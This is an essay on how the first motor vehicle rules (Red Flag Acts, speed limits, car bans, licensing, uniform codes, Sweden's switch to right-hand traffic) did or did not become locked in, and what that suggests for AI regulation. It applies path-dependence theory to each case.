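# How the first rules for motor vehicles became locked in, and what that suggests for AI regulation

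## What does it mean for an early rule to be locked in?

Between roughly 1865 and 1935, legislatures, courts and city governments made the first rules for motor vehicles, deciding how fast a car could go, who could drive it, who paid after a crash and who could use the street. Some of these rules are still in force. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 required cars on public roads to carry number plates, and British cars still carry them, although Parliament replaced the Act long ago. Other rules are gone, such as the British "Red Flag" law of 1865, which held steam-powered road vehicles to 2 miles per hour in towns and lasted until 1896, according to *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (Gordon, 2024), a history of the car's spread in the United States.

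Legislatures are now writing the first rules for artificial intelligence, and some writers on AI expect early choices to be hard to undo. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), for example, lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to shape AI's course. The car is a reasonable test of that expectation, because enough time has passed to see which early rules lasted. But a rule can last for two quite different reasons that look the same from the outside. It may do its job well and cheaply, as the number plate seems to, or people may have built so much around it that changing it would cause more trouble than putting up with it.

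The rule on who pays for a crash is a harder case than the number plate. In most American states, as in the first years of the car, an injured person can collect only by proving that the other party was careless, and otherwise bears the loss. This is called negligence, or fault, liability. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays even if it was careful, though the victim still has to show that the party's car caused the injury. Americans have argued for about a century over whether their states should have kept the fault rule for cars.

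### Where the idea comes from

Most of the vocabulary for describing lock-in comes from economists who studied technology. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) described a path-dependent sequence as one in which events long past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters of his machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. By the 1890s, better machines no longer needed that layout to prevent jams. But typists had already learned to touch-type on QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines. Manufacturers of rival keyboards switched to QWERTY too, because rearranging a machine cost less than retraining a typist.

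Such a sequence ends in lock-in, where a choice persists because changing it has become too costly, even where people would now prefer another. The usual cause is increasing returns, which means that the more people adopt a choice, the more they benefit from keeping it.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies these ideas to politics. The political scientist Paul Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for processes with increasing returns, where each step down a path makes it harder to leave. Many of his colleagues used it for any case where earlier events affect later ones, which covers nearly everything. He illustrates his narrower meaning with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. The first draw raises the share of the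 drawn colour from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, evenly split, a draw changes the share by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. So the early draws, which are close to pure luck, largely determine the final mix.

The sociologist James Mahoney calls an outcome path-dependent only if the analyst can trace it back to particular events and show that earlier conditions cannot explain those events (*Path dependence in historical sociology*, 2000, quoted in *Path dependency and contingency*, 2012). If the strongest interest group in the country wanted a rule, got it and kept it, Mahoney would not call the result path-dependent, however long the rule lasted.

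A critical juncture is a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen, two political scientists, complain that scholars of path dependence often pay little attention to these periods, even though their arguments rest on them. For cars, this means looking closely at the options legislators and judges had at the time, including the proposals that failed.

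### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur supplied the mathematics of lock-in. His early paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side has enough more drivers than the other, everyone joins it. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, may determine which side that is, and it need not be the better one.

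*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) contains a numerical example, which Puffert reprints in *Path dependence*, of two competing technologies, A and B. Each becomes more valuable to its next adopter as the number of earlier adopters grows, but B's value grows three times as fast.

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
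|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| B pays | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

Adopters arrive one at a time, and each chooses the option with the higher payoff at that moment. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so he chooses A. That raises A's payoff slightly and leaves B's unchanged, so every later adopter chooses A too. Yet B would have matched A's payoff after thirty adoptions and exceeded it from then on. If a hundred people adopt, and each block of ten receives the payoff in its column, A yields 1,450 in total, whereas B would have yielded 1,750.

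The same table can be used to calculate the cost of making B win. At the start, someone would have to subsidize each of the first ten adopters by 6 and each of the next ten by 3, about 90 in all. After that, B's payoff matches that of an untried A. If the same person waits until ninety people have adopted A, the next adopter gets 19 from A, and B needs fifty adopters of its own to match that. The subsidies then come to about 450, five times as much for the same improvement. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, since switching to B remains possible but becomes more expensive as more people adopt A.

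A wins every time in this example, so luck plays no part. In a companion model, half the adopters prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Once either technology leads by more than twenty adoptions, even people who would have preferred the other do better by adopting the leader. The companion model shows that an outcome can be unpredictable, while the table shows that it can be worse than the alternative. A historical case may fit only one of the two.

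### What can hold a legal rule in place

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to increasing returns. Formal institutions are hard to change, often by design, and groups that win political authority can use it to increase their advantage. It is also hard to tell which political arrangements are working badly. A traffic law should be easier to abandon than a typewriter keyboard in one respect, because a legislature can change the law for everyone on a single date, which scattered typists could not do with their keyboards. But at least four mechanisms can make a legal rule harder to change.

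Coordination is the simplest reason an early rule gets locked in. When everyone needs to do the same thing, nobody can switch alone, which is why Sweden had to move all its traffic from the left to the right on one morning in 1967.

A rule can also outlast the reasons for it because of sunk investment, meaning money already spent on things that only work under that rule. Spain's railway tracks are still a different width from France's, and Puffert reports an estimate that converting them would cost $5 billion.

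Organised beneficiaries can also lock in a rule, because they gain from it and are in a position to defend it. British regulations once required railways either to carry the collieries' small, outdated coal wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation, and the wagons survived until the state took over both the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War.

Habits of thought are the hardest to measure. A parent who teaches a child to stop at the kerb is passing on a decision about who the street belongs to, though neither probably thinks of it as one.

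These often work together. For instance, insurers invest in staff and records suited to one liability rule, which gives them a reason to organise to defend it.

### The objection that persistence proves nothing

In 1995, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied sharply to Arthur's conclusions in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They separate three claims that they think other writers confuse. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when it was made. In the third degree, people knew of a better option and could have taken it, either at the time or later, but did not. Only the third degree involves an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happens often.

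Their argument depends on what the adopters in Arthur's table know. If they can see the whole table and expect enough others to adopt, they will all choose B. If nobody can see it, choosing A is bad luck that nobody could have avoided. (They say B becomes the better choice at thirty adoptions if early adopters share in later gains, and at fifty if they do not. Adding up the columns in blocks of ten gives a tie at seventy in the second case, but this does not affect the argument.) The mistake is avoidable only if someone knows that B is better and fails to profit from that knowledge. They say such a person can usually buy the rights to B, sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later.

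Liebowitz and Margolis also challenge the best-known examples of lock-in. Betamax went on sale before VHS, and VHS overtook it because its larger cassette recorded for longer, which is what buyers wanted. Many people had believed that VHS beat a superior format by getting ahead early. For QWERTY, David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent. Puffert, who defends path dependence, reports a later estimate of about 10 percent, but concedes that switching would probably still not be worth the cost.

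The central point of this objection holds for the history of law. Even if a rule has lasted a century, that is not evidence that it is locked in, because useful rules last too.

The argument that markets correct themselves applies less well to legal rules, because it relies on somebody owning the better option. Nobody owns strict liability or can sell it at a loss to the first ten states. The coal wagons also suggest that law can make a mistake expensive to correct. Puffert cites research by the historian Scott, who estimated that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society as a whole. The railways could not collect enough of that gain to act, partly because they owed compensation to wagon owners. The old wagons went out of use once the ownership rules changed. Puffert is still cautious about calling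 this a third-degree case, since nobody has worked out what changing the rules earlier would have cost.

### A four-part test

A fair test for lock-in therefore has to ask for more than survival. The one used here has four parts:

1. A workable alternative was available at the time.
2. The choice turned on circumstances that have since passed.
3. An identifiable mechanism raised the cost of changing it.
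4. Places that chose otherwise still differ.

The first part deals with Liebowitz and Margolis's complaint about comparing real choices with imaginary ones. The second is a looser form of Mahoney's condition, requiring only that the original reasons no longer explain why the rule is there, rather than pure accident. The third requires being able to name who would bear the cost of changing the rule, and roughly why that cost grew, beyond saying that change is hard.

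The fourth part matters most, because it substitutes for an experiment that nobody can run. If one rule were simply better, countries that started with different rules should have moved towards it, unless their circumstances differ in some relevant way. The number plate seems to fail this part, since practically every country requires one, which suggests that it is a good idea rather than a rule countries are stuck with. Some other long-lived motor rules also fail at least one part.

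The test can miss real cases of lock-in. If every country had locked itself into the same poor rule, there would be no other country to compare with, and QWERTY would have difficulty meeting the fourth part of the test for that reason. A fail therefore does not prove that a rule is sound, though a pass can be treated as fairly good evidence of lock-in.

### Why the timing is awkward

In Arthur's table, B is easiest to choose at the start, when only the first column is visible. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

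The political theorist Langdon Winner made a related point in the same year, with less emphasis on ignorance. He argued that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technique, and less as their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and social habit. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, uses this argument to explain why she studied six early US Senate hearings on AI, held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach focuses on habits of thought. She argues that the industry's account of what AI is, and what government can feasibly do about it, was shaping the options before Congress had passed anything.

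Winner's phrase "very first time" is probably too strong. According to David, the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, several years after Remington began making them, and rival keyboards were still coming onto the market. Lock-in came in the mid-1890s, after typing schools and offices had organised themselves around the layout. For some twenty years before that, another keyboard could have become the standard. For a motor law, when it was enacted may likewise matter less than when insurers, road builders and drivers began to rely on it.

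## What happened to the strictest early rules?

Almost nobody had a reason to rely on the strictest early motor laws, and most were gone within a few decades. Britain's came first, and Parliament wrote them for farm machinery. By 1860, contractors were moving huge steam engines from farm to farm to plough fields, and the manufacturers wanted a clear right to run them on public roads. The Locomotive Act of 1861 granted that right and set tolls and speed limits. Four years later, Parliament cut the limits by more than half and required someone to walk ahead of the engine with a red flag.

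| Act | Open roads | Towns | Person walking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph | 5 mph | None |
| 1865 | 4 mph | 2 mph | 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 (England) | 4 mph | 2 mph | 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| 1896 (light vehicles) | 14 mph or less | 14 mph or less | None |
| 1903 (cars) | 20 mph | 20 mph or less | None |
| 1930 (cars) | No limit | No limit | None |
| 1934 (cars) | No limit | 30 mph | None |

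The 1865 Act also required a crew of at least three, one of whom walked ahead with the flag. The fears behind it were reasonable. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law student's article on what industrial history can teach AI regulators, quotes members of Parliament who described fatal accidents and nine-foot-wide engines on twelve-foot-wide roads. But members disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted the flag carrier right in front of the engine, and others wanted him at least a hundred yards ahead. One member, Mr Ayrton, thought that slow engines would only block the streets and that 10 mph would suit London better than 2.

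The Act covered any vehicle that moved by steam or by "any other than Animal Power". When light petrol cars began arriving from the Continent two decades later, they therefore legally counted as locomotives and faced the same limits as a fourteen-ton traction engine.

### When the flag went

The UK Parliament dropped the flag requirement for England in 1878, before Carl Benz patented his car in 1886. Section 29 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* replaced the paragraph that required the flag with one that doesn't mention it, under which someone had to walk at least twenty yards ahead and help horses to pass. Lindsey and many other writers date the end of the flag to 1896, which is wrong for England, though the walker and the 4 and 2 mph limits did last until then.

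The confusion is understandable, because some counties kept requiring a flag in their byelaws, although they had no power to. Nobody had specified the flag's size, and Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz engines, took advantage of this. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) reports that his young son carried a pencil with an inch of red ribbon as the flag, which infuriated the police.

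A prosecution from January 1896 shows what the law still required. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) describes how a Kent constable saw William Arnold's imported Benz pass his cottage at about 8 mph, chased it, presumably by bicycle, and caught it half an hour later. He complained that three people should have been in charge of the car, with one walking in front, but did not mention a flag. The court imposed fines totalling eight shillings and costs of nearly £4.

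Later that year, the UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted cars from the older Acts without repealing them. The exemption covered any vehicle that weighed under three tons unladen, pulled no more than one other vehicle and gave off no visible smoke or vapour. The older rules still applied to heavier machines, and the trade magazine Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still listed the 4 and 2 mph limits for them in 1916. Keeping those rules probably made the change easier to pass, since people who worried about traction engines had nothing to lose by it.

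### Did the Red Flag Act cost Britain its car industry?

The Act is now often cited in arguments about AI. Lindsey uses it to argue against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Lindsey argues that the British law held back the car for three decades and lost Britain its early lead to France, Germany and the United States, and that SB 1047 risked doing something similar to AI.

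Lindsey qualifies this claim considerably in a footnote, writing that proving the damage is beyond the article's scope and that the argument only requires that people believed in it. The footnote cites the 1865 parliamentary debate, a history of the early British car, and a 2015 newspaper column, *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*. But legislators cannot use a widespread belief that a law did harm to estimate how much harm a similar law would do.

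The dates are also a problem for the claim. Nobody could have delayed the petrol car in 1865, because it did not exist. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic*, part of a British government report of 1963, puts the first motor vehicle on British roads in 1888, which leaves eight years for the Acts to have held it back. (They may have done more to discourage steam carriages before then, but that is a different claim.)

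Economic historians disagree about how much the legislation mattered during those eight years. Maxcy and Silberston (1959), in *The Motor Industry*, thought it had stifled the industry until 1896. Others think it was unimportant. They point out that Britain had efficient steam engines and cheap coal, which gave it less reason to work on petrol engines, and that its large engineering firms mostly stayed out of car making. The firms that did make cars cared more about traditional engineering and technical quality than about production methods. Britain's smaller market might explain why it fell behind the United States, but France also lacked an American-sized market and did far better than Britain.

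Some people in the trade blamed the way companies were financed. Veteran Car Run's *An interesting read unsound finance* describes a 1900 paper in which the motoring campaigner Montagu complained of unsound finance and of company boards with too few practical motorists. He was particularly scathing about Harry Lawson, who had registered Britain's first motor manufacturing group in November 1895, nine months before Parliament changed the law. In May 1896 Lawson floated the Great Horseless Carriage Company with £750,000 of capital, of which £500,000 went into another of his companies, which bought patents. Montagu thought the patents were worth little or nothing.

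The Acts must have put off some buyers, since a car that had to follow a pedestrian was of little use. But this evidence supports a delay of a few years at most. Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914, and by the end of the 1920s it was one of the world's main car producers.

Lindsey's other argument is better. Parliament wrote a definition with one machine in mind, and the definition later covered a very different one. A fixed definition of a dangerous AI model could go out of date in the same way. That would be a problem whether or not the British car industry suffered. Lindsey is not against regulating AI, and the same article criticises early American steamboat and food laws for being too weak.

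The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, draws a different lesson in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), arguing that regulators tend to guard against the dangers they already know. In its account, early regulators knew about runaway horses, so they required cars to travel slowly behind someone who warned people, which gave the public less reason to learn how to behave around fast traffic. This is plausible, though the post offers no evidence about how the public behaved.

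### The 20 mph limit

In 1903 Parliament passed an Act that raised the speed limit for cars to 20 mph. Some motorists wanted no limit, and the debates were bitter. The Act was to expire after three years, which should have forced Parliament to reconsider the question.

Cunnane reports in *Royal conclusions* that a Royal Commission recommended abolishing the 20 mph limit for light cars and setting a 12 mph limit in towns, villages and other places that called for caution. In June 1907 a member of the UK Parliament asked for a bill on the subject, but the minister John Burns replied that there would probably be no time for one that year. Parliament instead kept renewing the old Act, which was meant to be temporary, until 1930. The 20 mph limit therefore lasted 24 years after most of the commissioners recommended abolishing it.

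Few drivers seem to have obeyed the speed limit. The penalties were stiff on paper, at up to £10 for a first offence and £50 for a third. But *Hold your horses*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that a court could not convict on one witness's opinion of a car's speed. The police turned to timing cars over a measured distance, in the "police traps" that motorists hated. One peer complained in the UK Parliament in 1907 that policemen in the counties around London were hiding in hedges and ditches beside the most open roads, while motorists drove through the villages as they liked. Critics accused some counties of running traps for the money. Another peer told Parliament in 1909 that the limit had totally failed to command obedience, that nobody felt any stigma in breaking it, and that some of his listeners had probably broken it themselves.

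Prosecutions went on for another two decades. In 1926 Commercial Motor reported that one trap on the Great West Road, on the edge of London, had led to summonses for 243 people. A member of Parliament doubted that prosecuting so many had deterred anybody.

The Road Traffic Act of 1930 abolished the 20 mph limit for cars without replacing it. In 1934, according to Commercial Motor, 7,343 people died on British roads. That year Parliament introduced a 30 mph limit, but only in built-up areas. It is still the default on street-lit roads in England. The Royal Commission had suggested a similar approach in 1906, letting drivers go faster on open roads but restricting them in populated areas.

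American speed limits were also low and hard to enforce. In *Street Rivals*, a history of how pedestrians lost the streets to cars, Norton (2007) reviewed the state codes for 1906 and found a median limit of 10 mph in cities. Local authorities often set lower limits. States raised their limits slowly. Indiana's went from 8 mph in 1906 to only 10 mph in 1919. Most of these rules aimed to hold cars to the speeds of the horse age, which took away the main reason for buying one. Norton calls such limits almost unenforceable, and some city residents wanted cars fitted with devices to cap their speed.

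### Places that banned cars

An outright ban is easier to enforce than a speed limit, because a constable only has to see the car. In August 1900 the government of Graubünden, a mountainous canton in eastern Switzerland, banned cars from all its roads after complaints about their speed, noise and smell. The German mouthwash manufacturer Karl August Lingner, who owned a castle there, had to use horses to pull his limousine from the cantonal border to his land.

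Voters kept the ban for 25 years. In 1906 the cantonal parliament drafted a law to open some of the roads, and a referendum in October 1907 rejected it. Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* counts nine votes against any relaxation before the tenth lifted the ban, with 52 percent in favour, on 21 June 1925. (Landwehr (2024), in *Graubünden*, counts at least nine votes in all. The two accounts also differ by a week on when the ban began.)

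Several groups benefited from the ban. Hauliers made their living from horses, and the canton had invested heavily in the Rhaetian Railway, which did not want competition from the roads. Farmers did not want to pay for roads so that rich visitors could drive on them and raise dust. Many resorts also supported the ban at first, because their guests came for peace and quiet.

The First World War broke up this coalition. The army took the horses, and lorries had to bring in supplies. Doctors wanted cars to reach patients in remote valleys. A post bus began running between Reichenau and Flims in 1919 and, according to Landwehr, cut the journey by two hours and fifty minutes. The resorts began to fear losing visitors to places that allowed cars. The ban had very little lasting effect. The number of vehicles rose tenfold within six years of its end, and Graubünden now has one of the highest rates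 of car ownership in Switzerland.

The Canadian province of Prince Edward Island went through something similar in less time. Its legislature banned cars from the roads in 1908, allowed them on some roads on certain days from 1913, and had dropped the remaining restrictions by about the end of the decade.

The ban on cars on Mackinac Island, a summer resort in Lake Huron, is still in force. The village council passed it in 1898, after carriage drivers complained that cars frightened their horses, and it has exceptions for emergency vehicles and a few other cases. The island's size probably helps explain why its ban lasted when Prince Edward Island's did not. Mackinac covers about four square miles, and almost everyone arrives by boat and can walk or cycle from there, whereas Prince Edward Island covers more than 2,000 square miles and its farmers had to get to town.

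Mackinac's ban also became more valuable as cars spread elsewhere, because car-free streets became rarer. Its hotels would probably lose visitors if the island allowed cars, whereas Graubünden's ban was driving visitors away from its resorts. The growing value of Mackinac's ban is a form of increasing returns, but it is less clear whether it is lock-in, because there is little sign that the islanders would prefer to have cars.

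### Why most of them gave way

Weak enforcement made the speed limits easy to abandon, because drivers were already ignoring them. It does not explain why Graubünden abandoned its ban, which the authorities enforced.

The growing number of car owners also mattered, but again less in Graubünden than in Britain, where every new motorist had a reason to dislike the 20 mph limit. Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925* reports only 136 passenger cars in the canton in 1925, far too few to swing a referendum. Most of the people who voted to lift the ban must have been thinking of buses, doctors and hotel guests.

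The clearest difference between the rules that lasted and those that fell quickly is that people made a living from the ones that lasted. Lindsey says that railway and carriage companies lobbied for the 1865 Act, though other accounts dispute this. If they did, they could not stop Parliament from exempting cars within about a decade of the first ones arriving in Britain. Graubünden's hauliers and railway helped keep cars out for 25 years, until the war and the post bus turned their allies against them. Mackinac's carriage drivers still have their ban on cars after more than 125 years.

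## How did licences, number plates and uniform traffic codes take hold?

Rules for identifying cars and drivers outlived the speed limits that legislatures passed alongside them. In 1901 New York became the first American state to make owners register their cars, for one dollar, and display their initials on the back. Under Britain's Act of 1903, councils issued each car a number, which helped the police trace drivers who did not stop. By 1918 every American state issued plates. Registration raised money, and a state gained from it even if its neighbours did not do the same.

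Driver licensing spread much more slowly. Massachusetts and Missouri began it in 1903, but neither required a test (Nix, 2016, *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?*). In 1908, Rhode Island became the first state to require both a licence and a test. The counts below come from a federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), and leave out Alaska and Hawaii.

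| States, out of 48, by the end of | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a licence law | 10 | 14 | 22 | 44 | 47 | 48 |
| With a driving test | 2 | 6 | 13 | 33 | 42 | 48 |

Missouri introduced its first driving test 49 years after its first licence law. Britain issued licences from 1904 but did not require new drivers to take a test until 1935. Some states licensed paid drivers, or chauffeurs, first. New York required chauffeurs to pass an examination from 1910, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but most other drivers in the state needed no licence until 1924. Henry Ford got his first licence in 1919, at 56, when Michigan began issuing them.

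Campaigners for licensing had figures suggesting that it saved lives. Barber (1928), in *The Uniform Vehicle Code and the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, compared regional changes from 1920 to 1926. In the Northeast, where testing was common, road deaths rose by 64 percent while car registrations rose by 158 percent. In the South, which had hardly any licensing, deaths rose by 230 percent and registrations by 194 percent. This is weak evidence, because heavy traffic had come to the Northeast earlier and the regions differed in other ways too.

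Barber also cited a better study by the National Safety Council, which compared seven states before and after they adopted licensing, using states without licensing as a baseline. It found 4 to 32 percent fewer deaths, or 20 percent on average. But those seven states also had strong motor vehicle departments, so the tests may not explain the whole reduction.

### One code for 48 states

By the 1920s, local traffic rules varied confusingly from city to city. Stark, in *The Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, describes a friend's attempts to turn left on a drive from Washington to New York. In Washington, drivers pulled into the junction on the far right and waited for the signal to change. The friend tried this in Baltimore and was reprimanded, because drivers there turned from the centre. So he moved to the centre in Philadelphia, where he should have stopped at the right-hand kerb. In New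 York he edged into the traffic on Fifth Avenue before learning that he was supposed to watch a signal two blocks away.

Herbert Hoover, then US Secretary of Commerce, convened a National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in 1924 to deal with rising traffic deaths. Nearly a thousand delegates attended its second meeting, in March 1926. Hoover told them that the states had to solve the problem together rather than leave it to the federal government (National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, 1926). The delegates approved a Uniform Vehicle Code, a set of model laws that each state could copy.

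The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) lists the 34 members of the committee that prepared the draft. They included police chiefs, state officials, insurers and executives from street railway, truck and taxi companies. Several worked on uniform state laws, either professionally or as commissioners. J. Allen Davis, who wrote the text, was a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California. Nobody on the list represented a pedestrian organisation, although two members came from the National Safety Council or had led it, and two women are listed with only their home towns.

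The draft consisted of three acts:

- The first covered registration, number plates and proof of ownership.
- The second required a licence and a test, with a minimum age of 16 for ordinary drivers.
- The third contained the rules of the road, including keeping to the right and stopping after an accident.

The draft also set speed limits of 15 mph in congested districts, 20 mph in residential ones and 35 mph in open country. Under these "prima facie" limits, a court would presume that a faster driver was in the wrong, but the driver could try to show that the speed was reasonable.

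States could adopt only part of the package. The licensing act, for instance, let officials excuse from testing anyone who had already driven satisfactorily in the state for a year. This probably made the act easier to pass, since existing drivers had the most reason to object, but it also left untested drivers on the road.

In October 1928 Barber counted 15 states that had adopted the Code's rules of the road or changed their laws to follow them. *Ways and Means to Traffic Safety* (National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, 1930) reported that about 23 states had adopted at least part of the Code by May 1930. The Conference (1934) later counted 34 states that had adopted its model laws "in whole or substantial part". These counts are generous, and they come from the people promoting the Code.

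States made most of their early progress on the rules of the road and much less on licensing, probably because road rules benefit more from coordination. A state that adopts its neighbours' rule for left turns helps visiting drivers avoid mistakes, and the benefit grows as more states adopt the same rule. A driving test in Ohio, however, works about as well whether or not Indiana has one.

A committee of about a hundred drafted a separate model traffic ordinance for cities, sent out 10,000 copies for comment and published the final version in August 1928. Barber noted that Los Angeles, which had passed a new ordinance in 1925, already had substantially the same rules. More than 3,000 municipalities received the model, according to *Unified Rules*, a newspaper report from 1929, and motor clubs campaigned for its adoption. New Jersey did not wait for the final version and enacted most of a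 preliminary draft for the whole state.

The 1926 Code was already influencing this second text. Some members of the ordinance committee wanted to let drivers overtake on the right in cities, where many already did so without obvious harm. Stark says the committee refused mainly because it thought the practice dangerous, but partly because the Code banned it and no state had legalised it. The states eventually allowed it on roads with several lanes, so the early wording at most delayed the change.

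### Driving on the right

The side of the road people drive on is the clearest case of coordination lock-in, and the choice predates the car. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* dates the first known laws on it to 1736 in Saxony and 1756 in England. It mentions the usual explanations for the choice of side, such as keeping a rider's sword hand free, but does not rely on them much.

Sweden drove on the left while its neighbours on the European mainland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had their steering wheels on the left, which put the driver next to the kerb. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters still voted to keep driving on the left. Parliament overrode them in 1963, by a majority of almost six to one, because traffic across the borders was growing quickly.

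Waiting had made the change much more expensive. Officials estimated its cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million ($120 million) by 1967. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the rise; Sweden had far more vehicles, signals and junctions to convert. The last figure includes some things the country would have bought anyway, since more than half of the 4,020 new buses replaced vehicles that were due to retire. The government paid for nearly all of it with a special tax on vehicles, and car owners had to buy new headlamps.

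The preparations took more than three years. Workers altered about 800 traffic signals and put up or replaced some 220,000 signs. They painted the new road markings in white beside the old yellow ones, and drivers had to obey the yellow markings until the day of the switch. Researchers also tested early practice in a simulator. People who drove on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes, so the commission in charge decided against early training.

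Sweden switched to driving on the right on Sunday 3 September 1967. Most of the country stopped ordinary traffic for five hours, and Stockholm stopped it for up to 28. Popular Science describes how, at 4:50 a.m., the few vehicles still on the road stopped, moved to the right and waited ten minutes before driving on.

Fatal accidents stayed well below the seasonal average for the first two months, while the total number of accidents was about normal. Lower speed limits, nearly 150,000 volunteers at pedestrian crossings and ordinary nervousness probably all helped. The improvement wore off within about two years. Pedestrians had more trouble adjusting, and about twice as many as before looked the wrong way first. Even so, a poll taken nearly two months after the switch found 57 percent of Swedes in favour of it and 20 percent against.

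After Sweden changed, the European countries still driving on the left were all islands: Britain, Ireland, Cyprus, Malta and Iceland, which switched in 1968. A country with few or no land borders gains little by matching the mainland, and British cars would have had their steering wheels on the wrong side. Sweden had a stronger reason to change and could do so more easily, but the switch still cost the equivalent of 5 percent of a year's total spending on motor transport.

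### A driver in every vehicle

International road treaties also required every vehicle to have a driver, a rule that would have seemed too obvious to discuss. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic included it, and the 1968 Vienna Convention repeated it almost word for word: "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." Both also required drivers to be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times, which suggests the drafters had in mind traffic that still included animals.

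For decades this caused no problems. Then companies began building cars that could drive themselves, and a country that allowed one to travel without a human driver risked breaking the treaty. The United States had joined only the 1949 convention. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2012 that automated vehicles were probably legal there, partly because a human's ability to step in would probably satisfy the convention. That argument is weaker for an empty car, but some American states allowed driverless taxis anyway, and by 2020 members of the public could ride in them in Arizona.

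Countries in the Vienna Convention amended it in two stages. An amendment in force since 2016 permits automated systems that a driver can override or switch off. The original sentence requiring a driver remains, but under Article 34 bis, which took effect on 14 July 2022, an automated driving system satisfies that requirement if it complies with a country's own technical rules and its laws on how such vehicles may operate. This applies only within that country's territory.

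This was easy compared with moving Sweden's traffic to the other side of the road. Nobody had to rebuild a road or replace a bus, and the convention allows an amendment to take effect unless at least a third of the member countries object within a year. The assumption had lasted so long mainly because nobody had needed to change it until recently.

### Letting drivers set the speed limit

Early legislators chose a speed limit and tried to make drivers obey it, usually without much success. American traffic engineers came to prefer basing limits on how fast people already drive. They measure the speed of cars on an uncongested stretch of road, find the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, and post a limit close to it. If that speed is 41 mph, the limit will usually be 40.

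Engineers were using this 85th-percentile method by about 1940. Its best-known scientific support came from David Solomon's 1964 federal study of rural highways. Solomon found that cars travelling at around the average speed or a little above had the fewest crashes, and that much slower and much faster cars had more.

Shill (2020) argues in *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* that the method pushes speeds up. In his example, a street has a 30 mph limit but 85 percent of drivers travel at 40 or below, so officials raise the limit to 40. Drivers respond by going faster, and the next survey supports 45. The federal traffic manual then in force recommended a limit within 5 mph of the measured speed, so officials could post 50. Shill also objects that the method counts only drivers, although people on foot have more to lose. He quotes the Federal Highway Administration, which publishes the manual,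 conceding that the original research "may not be valid under scrutiny".

Defenders of the method reply that most drivers choose a sensible speed for the road. They argue that a much lower limit turns these drivers into offenders without slowing them down, and that a mix of drivers who obey the limit and drivers who don't may be more dangerous than either group alone. There is some evidence that lower limits don't slow drivers much. A federal study published in 1997 found that raising or lowering posted limits typically changed drivers' speeds by less than 2 mph. This finding also casts doubt on Shill's example, in which drivers speed up by 5 mph after the sign changes.

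But a small change in average speed can hide a larger change among the fastest drivers. Shill cites insurance industry research on Boston, which cut its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2017. Average speed barely changed, but the odds of a driver exceeding 35 mph fell by about 29 percent. The upward spiral is therefore probably slower than Shill suggests, but it still seems hard to justify setting urban speed limits with a method based largely on rural highways.

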